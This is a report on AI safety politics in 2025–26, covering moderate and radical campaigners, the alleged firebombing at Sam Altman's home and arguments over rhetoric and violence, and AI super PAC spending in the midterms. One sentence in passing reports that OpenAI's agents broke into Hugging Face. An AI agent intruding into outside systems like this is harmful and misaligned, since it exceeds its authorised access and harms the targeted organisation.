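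Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they have harmful goals. In *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, published in August 2025, he contrasts radicals, who demand burdensome restrictions on AI, with moderates like himself, who look for easy measures that companies might adopt. Shlegeris accepts the common criticism that moderates become too friendly to companies by spending time with their staff, but he thinks this matters less than the advantage of having a well-informed audience. If he gets a technical detail wrong, people at the companies notice and stop listening to him. Radicals mostly address people who can't spot such errors, so they have less reason to correct them.

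His argument is about which work helps people think accurately, and he doesn't claim that radicals are wrong about the danger. Its weak point is that company staff can correct an outsider's mistake about how a model works, but they have the same financial reason as their employer to believe that cheap measures will be enough. A moderate who wants to stay credible with them could learn a lot about models and still become too optimistic about companies.

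Two months later Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, divided the community differently. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he described one camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely, because it thinks someone will build it anyway, and another that opposes racing. His institute had just published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Tegmark thought the statement was a convenient way to tell the camps apart, since the heads of the leading American AI companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction but not this one. He also mentioned someone at a leading company who agreed with the new statement but feared that signing would harm his career. If so, people can keep their views private because of professional pressure,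 which makes a list of signatures an unreliable way to sort them.

Some readers objected that naming two sides helps to create them. Shlegeris fits neither description well, because he works on making a race less dangerous but does not want one. Some psychological evidence supports the objection. In experiments that Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971, schoolboys gave more money to members of their own group even though they believed the groups reflected only a preference for one painter over another. But the disagreement existed before Tegmark named the sides. Arnold and 80,000 Hours had already reached different conclusions about OpenAI, and a researcher offered a job there has to decide whether to take it. Asking people whether they would take such a job, or whether they support a particular ban, would reveal the disagreement without assigning them to a side.

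### For and against a mass movement

Unlike Shlegeris's moderates, who need only a small audience of specialists, PauseAI wants a large one. The group, which the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, seeks an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. It argues that companies in a race can't stop on their own, and that governments won't make them stop unless voters demand it. Since polls already show that most people are worried, PauseAI sees its main task as turning that worry into political pressure. In its view, private advice from experts can't create this pressure, because the industry can afford more lobbyists and offers politicians growth.

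Anton Leicht made the opposite case in a 2025 essay, *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement*. He thought a mass movement would be hard to steer. Larger interests such as labour groups could take it over, or its most extreme members could come to represent it, and either would undermine the experts who negotiate over details. Opponents could also dismiss it as the creation of a few rich donors. His worry about extreme members depends on whether outsiders can tell a movement's factions apart, as people could in the experiments that found a benefit for moderates. Arrests and attacks since the essay have made that question more pressing.

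With only three staff, the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. It did so by talking about extinction, the argument that ranked last with the public. Legislators may respond differently because they have more time to hear the reasoning or more interest in national security. Their support has not yet produced a British law on advanced AI, which PauseAI would attribute to a lack of attention from voters.

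The largest popular movement about AI opposes data centres, and safety advocates did not build it. By July 2026 more than 500 organizations from 47 states had joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition, according to Waging Nonviolence. The movement has attracted conservatives and progressives and won local moratoriums. Leicht could point out that its members chose their own demands, which concern water, electricity and noise rather than dangerous models. A supporter of a pause could reply that AI companies can't train larger models without data centres. But blocking a site in one town may only move it to another.

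The technology founder who wants campaigners to stop opening with extinction expects campaigns about children or jobs to produce testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which would also help with catastrophic risks. He calls this overlap the least proven part of his argument. In the Engagious focus groups, however, participants supported six proposals, including government tests of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. People may therefore support the rules that safety advocates want without believing that AI threatens extinction or thinking badly of AI companies.

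## Protest and violence against AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Campaigners disagree about which tactics are acceptable for getting AI companies to slow down or stop. Most keep to lobbying and legal protest. A few have blocked office doors, and in November 2025 one of these campaigners allegedly threatened to murder OpenAI employees. In April 2026 a man with no role in any of the campaign groups allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

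### From lobbying to blockades

ControlAI has the least confrontational tactics. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as a 2023 offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. The group advertises, once by flying a blimp over an international summit on AI safety, and asks legislators to sign statements about extinction risk, but it holds no demonstrations.

PauseAI campaigns for new laws through public protests, petitions and meetings with politicians. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has local groups in many places, and Holly Elmore runs a separate American organization, PauseAI US. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 pause letter inspired the group's name. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to use violence or break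 the law.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They founded Stop AI in 2024. People who choose civil disobedience usually argue that legal protest is too slow for an emergency and that accepting arrest proves they are sincere. Reichstadter had used the same methods in 2022, when he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

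In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, while two other people did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. The London strikers sought coordination among the companies by asking the head of DeepMind to say publicly that it would stop developing its most advanced models if the other major companies did too.

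Stop AI was also hostile to other people who worry about AI. Transformer reports that a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs the trust that helps govern Anthropic, a murderer. Another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. Émile Torres, who helped coin the term TESCREAL and is one of the best-known critics of AI safety, supported the group.

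On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after callers told police that Kirchner, a senior member of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

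### The attacks of April 2026

The fullest account of the first attack is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The agent alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's home and set fire to the top of a gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

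Prosecutors base their account of the motive mostly on a document that police found on the suspect. According to the affidavit, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors, and one part was about "our impending extinction".

The SF District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) lists state charges that include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that covers firebombs. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence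 showed that its purpose was to change public policy or coerce officials.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told the Associated Press (2026) that he had acted from "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". She had said at an earlier hearing that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February, according to Courthouse News. After a hearing on 8 July, covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for a programme that replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for that. The judge set 19 August for a preliminary hearing to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

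The defence and the prosecution could both be partly right about the motive, since a person in psychosis can still take the subject of his fears from what he has been reading.

Moreno-Gama had used the forums of two campaign groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says he attended no events and had no role in the group. It has an obvious interest in saying so, though investigators could check most of these details. After the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when the group realized investigators might need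 them.

Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he also wrote to the hosts of a podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

Much less is known about the second incident. Just before 3 a.m. on Sunday 12 April, police went to Altman's neighbourhood after a report of possible gunshots. The city's police department, SFPD (2026), said a car carrying two people had driven past a residence at about that time. Officers arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old, seized three guns and booked both people for negligent discharge of a firearm. The police statement did not mention Altman or give a motive.

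*After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted the shooting as a second attack on the house, but said it was unclear whether the pair were targeting Altman. OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The police did not book the pair for shooting at an inhabited house, which is a separate and more serious offence in California. So there is no good public evidence that the shooting had anything to do with AI.

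Earlier that week, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that Princeton researchers had recorded at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Most opposition to data centres is about local nuisances, so warnings about human extinction probably don't explain most of these cases.

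### Who blamed whom

Hours after the firebombing, Altman published a blog post that called fear of AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also mentioned a New Yorker article about him from a few days earlier, in which many anonymous sources questioned his honesty. He called it "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. NonZero Newsletter took this to mean that the article had helped cause the attack. The FBI's affidavit does not support that idea. It does not mention the article, and the document it describes is about extinction and the heads of several companies, not Altman's honesty. Moreno-Gama's "midnight" message also came four months before the article.

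Later in April, Altman discussed the attacks and Anthropic on the podcast Core Memory. The news site index.vn quotes him saying that "doomerism" from other AI companies had not helped, and that "the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI doesn't help". The site interpreted this as partly blaming Anthropic for the attack. The quoted words are milder and may mean only that Anthropic had made a tense atmosphere worse.

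Some industry supporters blamed safety advocates directly. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticized "incendiary rhetoric" without naming a side. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some talk about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to labeling all critics "doomers". After reading Lehane's full remarks, he said that Lehane had also acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI.

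The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI condemned the attack immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes extinction risk very seriously, called such violence immoral and ineffective in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, and wrote, "Nothing hurts your cause more." PauseAI called it opportunistic to use the attack against peaceful campaigners. It argued that without organized movements, people would still be frightened but would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, also said the safety community was not to blame. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and said the community should actively work to prevent this.

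Several people pointed out that AI executives had themselves warned of catastrophe. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The column argues that his call for calm was unconvincing because OpenAI was spending money to fight regulation, and that people who can control AI companies through laws are less likely to turn to violence. Altman's past warnings make it harder for him to blame others for the same message, but they don't settle whether the message is dangerous.

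### Can apocalyptic warnings lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of what she calls AI panic, made the most specific version of the accusation. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalize "young, anxious followers", even if nobody tells them to be violent. Her examples were Eliezer Yudkowsky's insistence that extinction is imminent and a documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence.

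Research on radicalization suggests that extreme beliefs are a poor predictor of violence. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argued in 2017 that researchers should study radical opinions and radical actions separately, because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them. Many of those who do act have other motives, such as revenge, loyalty to friends or a wish for status. Apocalyptic beliefs fit this pattern. For example, the tens of thousands of Americans who expected the world to end in October 1844 waited for it peacefully.

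The believers of 1844, however, thought that God would end the world and that nobody could prevent it. Someone who thinks a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that stopping them would save humanity, has a possible reason for violence that those believers lacked. It is still a bad reason, because an AI company would replace a murdered executive and carry on.

In survey experiments that the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe published in 2014, mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight", increased support for political violence, mainly among people with aggressive personalities. The experiments measured attitudes, not behaviour, and a prediction of extinction is not a violent metaphor. The podcast host John Sherman came closer to the language Kalmoe tested when he remarked that burning down AI laboratories would be the proper reaction to the danger. The Center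 for AI Safety hired Sherman in 2025 to communicate with the public, then quickly parted ways with him when the remark came to light, according to Transformer.

In 2015, Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone attackers with members of terrorist groups. They found a history of mental illness in about 32 percent of the lone attackers and 3 percent of the group members. This supports part of Ward's account of her client, but it doesn't rule out that the rhetoric contributed, since people who are already ill may be most affected by a frightening message.

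It is hard to tell from the number of attacks whether harsher warnings increase violence. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that ten million people believe AI may soon kill everyone, and each has a one in ten million chance of attacking someone over it in a given year. That gives an average of one attack a year. If harsher warnings doubled each person's chance, the average would rise to two, which is a serious harm, even though almost all of the ten million would still attack no one. An observer could easily miss the change, because two or more attacks would happen in about 26 percent of years even if the average stayed at one.

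Weiss-Blatt's claim is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't imply that people with good grounds to expect extinction should stop warning about it. Earlier in 2025, Torres had similarly predicted that effective altruists might begin to talk about "targeted killings". But the first person to make a serious threat came from Stop AI, a group that disliked effective altruists and that Torres supported. Torres denounced the threat.

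PauseAI's claim that organized groups restrain people also has some support. In 2014, Gill and two colleagues found that family or friends had known of a lone attacker's violent intentions in about 64 percent of 119 cases. Someone close to a potential attacker therefore often has a chance to intervene, as Stop AI's members did when they reported the November threat. Stop AI's rule against violent talk worked as intended with Moreno-Gama, but once he stopped posting, the group could no longer see what he was thinking. Such a rule protects a forum's other members and its reputation but does not by itself prevent an attack.

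Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, recommends that companies and governments engage with AI's critics instead of dismissing them as enemies of technology. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. If he is right, calling peaceful campaigners extremists could make violence more likely.

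### Looking for a radical flank effect

The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderate wing more credible. He thought the movement against AI companies was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe. He was applying a general historical pattern within days of the attack. The experiments on radical flanks found that moderates gain a little or nothing, and none involved an attempt to kill a named person.

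Moderates may not gain much from the contrast with radicals here, because the public can't easily tell them apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and PauseAI organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Krishnan's word "doomers" covers everyone from the attacker to researchers at AI companies. Fortune's headline for *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Elmore expects people to find it harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush" as they learn more about AI.

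Opinion polls can't easily show an effect in either direction, because worry about AI was already growing. A Stanford report with figures for 2025 found that 52 percent of people in the countries surveyed, and 64 percent of Americans, were nervous about products that use AI. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, in the same week as the firebombing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Any rise in concern after April could come from these events, and it would not necessarily mean more support for PauseAI.

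PauseAI's size and income are not much better measures. Anyone can join its Discord server, as the suspect did, so the number of members there is a poor measure of active support. Its largest funder already wanted a pause and did not need a radical flank to make the group look reasonable. An increase in donations from people who had avoided the group would be better evidence, since that is roughly what Herbert Haines looked for in the civil rights movement. The only effect on activists that Goldman reports is negative. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

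Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the firebombing happened, and she had to spend part of the trip answering questions about it. Congress still worked on AI safety afterward, including on the FRONTIER Act and the Senate bill. The summer's break-ins and the approaching elections explain that work better than the firebombing, which gave legislators no new information about AI.

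OpenAI responded mostly by trying to improve the public's opinion of AI. Lehane said the company had to convince people that AI would be good for them and their families. In August Altman said on a podcast that the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining its benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). He also said that public scepticism about rapid change was probably healthy. In these remarks, neither man offered moderate opponents something they wanted, such as independent audits, as a company might do to isolate its radical opponents.

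None of this evidence isolates the effect of the attack. Social Change Lab could plan its survey around the M25 blockade, but nobody can plan one around a surprise attack. Researchers could still run an experiment by having some people read a news report of the firebombing and others read about something else, then asking both groups about PauseAI. They could also vary whether the report called the suspect a "doomer", to test whether the label makes people blame peaceful campaigners for what he allegedly did.

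## AI money in the 2026 US elections

A few people threatened or attacked AI companies in 2026, but many more tried to influence the industry through that year's congressional elections. Donors on every side of the debate used super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts but may not donate to candidates. Much of the money came from people who build AI or invest in it, even on the side that wanted stricter rules.

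### The donors and their aims

Leading the Future, a political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network's backers share Andreessen's objections to regulation, also argue that regulation helps China, and want one federal law to replace state rules. They support Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

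Public First began a few months later as a rival. It wants binding rules for the most advanced AI companies, and it too has an arm for each party, because its leaders think both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit branch. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both networks accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They differ most over preemption.

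Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, take a populist position. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. According to Gage, both groups believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", so that candidates would be afraid to accept the industry's help.

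Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that none of it would necessarily have happened "absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws." Levine's reply to Ngo applies here too, since investors in AI already had commercial reasons to resist regulation. But once one network had formed, its money gave the other side a reason to raise more.

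Researchers found that most of the resulting advertisements, in a library of more than 175, never raised AI as an issue (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). American Mission, for example, spent about $372,000 showing an advertisement that promoted a Republican as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Its only reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Advertisements like this probably did little to turn voters against either AI camp, though they may have reinforced ordinary dislike between the parties.

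### The race for New York's 12th district

Leading the Future made Alex Bores, a state assembly member and sponsor of the RAISE Act, its main target when he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Rogelberg reports that the group spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, while groups favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent of the vote.

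Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

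The attacks made Bores nationally known and gave safety donors a strong reason to pay for his defence. But his supporters spent more than twice as much as his attackers, so his rise may have come more from their advertisements than from sympathy over the attacks. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as an election approaches. The attacks could even have helped him early in the race and hurt him later. If he was only a few thousand votes short, a small loss of support in the last weeks could have been enough to defeat him.

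His defeat isn't good evidence that voters oppose AI regulation either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so voters who wanted AI regulation could still choose him. He was also expected to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

On election night, Lasher told the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He evidently thought rejecting both would be popular. That is close to what Guardrails Alliance wants, except that Lasher treated Anthropic's allies as part of the same problem.

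Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly meant to show other politicians that the industry will punish them for regulating without its consent, or that safety donors will defend them if they do. Neither message was clear, because the candidate the industry opposed lost to someone with similar policies, and the safety groups could not say they had elected a champion. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race the same day, after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed. He had made an issue of AI super PAC money in his campaign.

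By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Observers told him that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. However, primaries effectively decide who represents safe districts, so donors who want to influence those seats have a reason to spend early regardless of AI's popularity.

### Why the totals differ

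Published totals for AI money in these elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. The largest, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses White's tracker but counts only the AI groups. Other totals count donations instead of spending. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) adds up gifts from AI companies and their wealthiest backers, and *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports Leading the Future's own fundraising claim.

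| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts to super PACs and nonprofits that need not name their donors | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $140 million | Money Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
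| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs in federal filings up to 6 November | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in primaries only | Sledge |

The best estimate of AI super PAC spending is therefore $72 million to $79 million. The remaining difference is probably due to which groups each tracker includes. By Gage's count, Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, while the safety and populist groups, which wanted more regulation, spent $44.4 million, about 60 percent more. Leading the Future also kept over $20 million for later elections.

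Even the higher estimate is small beside everything else that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts at $3.69 billion:

79 million ÷ 3,690 million ≈ 2.1 percent

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

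The table counts the candidates Gage and White name as supported or opposed by AI groups. It leaves out Leading the Future's many races in safe seats. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group allied with Leading the Future.

| Group | What it did | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported them | 3 lost | 1 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Supported them | 4 lost | None |
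| Public First | Supported them | 4 lost, 1 won | 4 won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed them | 6 lost | None |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed them | 4 lost | 1 lost |

Three of Leading the Future's candidates lost: Darline Graham, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, and House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Graham was by far its largest expense, at $3.2 million to $4.8 million depending on the source. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim counts South Carolina as the network's only competitive race. White lists its money for Buckhout as primary spending, which may partly explain the difference. Leading the Future's one winner outside its safe seats was Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida.

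The winning Democrats backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. The only Republican winner it backed was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The two populist groups defeated all ten people they targeted, or 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is counted twice because both groups opposed him.

Party explains nearly all of these results. The five lists contain 24 different candidates, 18 Republicans and 6 Democrats. Seventeen of the Republicans lost and five of the Democrats won, so predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, without considering AI money, would have been right for 22 of the 24.

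Democrats won all three races in which the AI groups took opposite sides. In Montana and North Carolina, Leading the Future had helped the Republican, whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. In Florida, Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.

The populists' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Suppose that each of their nine Republican targets already had an 85 percent chance of losing. If the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose without any help from the populists would be:

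0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23

Results across the country tend to move together in a wave election, which makes a clean sweep even more likely. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. The wave explains less well the defeat of Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

AI money could still have affected a few close races. A fairer test would compare each candidate with others from the same party in similar districts where AI groups didn't spend. The Ohio Senate race is a reason to expect a small effect. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to keep Husted's seat Republican, nearly as much as all the AI groups spent nationwide, but Democrat Sherrod Brown beat him.

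### Did voters care?

Estimates of how many Americans voted because of AI vary widely with the question asked. When a New York Times/Siena poll let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres as the "most important" one in deciding their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3 percent picked AI as "the most important problem facing the US today". Gage reports that in an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor.

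These results can all be accurate, because a question that allows one answer misses any issue a voter ranks second or lower, while a voter can call any number of issues "major". AI was therefore a common concern but rarely the deciding one. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reached a similar conclusion in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). AI drove only 1 percent of votes in his survey, but respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on.

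Both AI camps had reasons to misjudge how much AI would influence votes. Before the election, safety groups said that AI would move votes, which would make their support more valuable to politicians. Industry groups replied that safety groups were preparing to take credit for other people's victories. Hashim and colleagues think the truth is somewhere in between, because AI added to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small number of intense voters can matter, as they do on abortion and gun safety.

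### Local votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say in 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and the side opposed to construction won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or stated opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports Ohio results ranging from outright bans to bans on centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

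These places are not typical of the country, because residents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where a project has already made people angry. The 13 failed proposals are harder to discount as unrepresentative, because somebody thought voters might accept them.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the same Newsweek discussion that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in these votes. That fits the polls, but people can vote against a local data centre because of noise, water or bills without wanting strict rules for AI models.

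### Are voters dividing by party?

Democrats and Republicans differed only a little on AI in several 2026 polls. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* compares results from Heatmap News, the Pew Research Center, the AI Policy Institute and Reuters/Ipsos.

| Subject of the question | Pollster | Gap between the parties (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A national moratorium on data centres | Heatmap News | 11 |
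| Who is to blame for rising electricity costs | Pew | 11 |
| Compulsory safety review before a model's release | AI Policy Institute | 12 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | Pew | 13 |
| Worry about losing one's own job | Reuters/Ipsos | 14 |

Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans favoured the moratorium. Penta Group, a consultancy, gives the subjects of the other questions but not their wording or the results by party. The wording matters a lot because a question about a "safety review" sounds more attractive than one about government permission to release a product, though both could describe the same law.

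*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) cites a June poll by the AI Policy Institute in which respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one. The institute campaigns for AI safeguards, so its poll questions need particularly careful reading. It called partisan differences "negligible". The parties differed by 12 points, which isn't negligible, but the gap matters less when most people in both parties are on the same side.

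Neither party had yet persuaded voters that it handled AI better. A commenter on Herd's essay cites a poll in which 22 percent preferred the Democrats on AI, 23 percent preferred the Republicans, and 51 percent chose neither or saw no difference. Only about 20 percent chose neither or saw no difference on immigration, crime, the environment and abortion.

This evidence suggests that issue polarization over AI is modest among voters and that many in both parties have turned against the industry. The partisan gap may widen, as the one over global warming did after being about the same size in 2001, but the questions are too different to support a forecast.

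Donors are divided too, but mostly not by party. Leading the Future and Public First each support both Democrats and Republicans. Politicians don't divide neatly by party either. The Trump administration has tried to speed up AI infrastructure, but Penta Group notes that the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren and the populist Republican Josh Hawley jointly demanded that data centres disclose their energy use. A House committee also approved an AI security bill by 29 votes to 0. Such agreement is easiest on disclosure and may break down over enforcement, as in the early state laws.

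### Party leaders and cues

Merkley and Stecula's work on climate suggests that voters could divide over AI if they hear about it mainly from politicians they distrust. In 2026, however, candidates from both parties were sending similar messages about it. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes how the backlash against data centres turned both Democrats and Republicans into sceptics. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. Voters who follow their party's leaders had little reason to divide over AI while those leaders were competing to take the same position.

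The Democrats' signal was stronger, though. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The Democrats' House campaign committee included AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. If Republican voters hear criticism of AI mostly from Democrats, they may come to see it as a Democratic cause, whatever they thought before.

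An experiment could test for such negative polarization by showing people the same proposal, such as mandatory testing before a model's release, with sponsors from the Democratic Party, the Republican Party, both or neither. Majority support for a moratorium among Republicans is only a rough substitute for this experiment. It suggests that the president's enthusiasm for AI has not settled the question for his voters, but some of them may not know his position.

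### What the Republican defeats mean for cooperation

Public First lost most of the Republicans it had hoped to work with in the new Congress. This matters because Democrats, even with 56 Senate seats, would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills.

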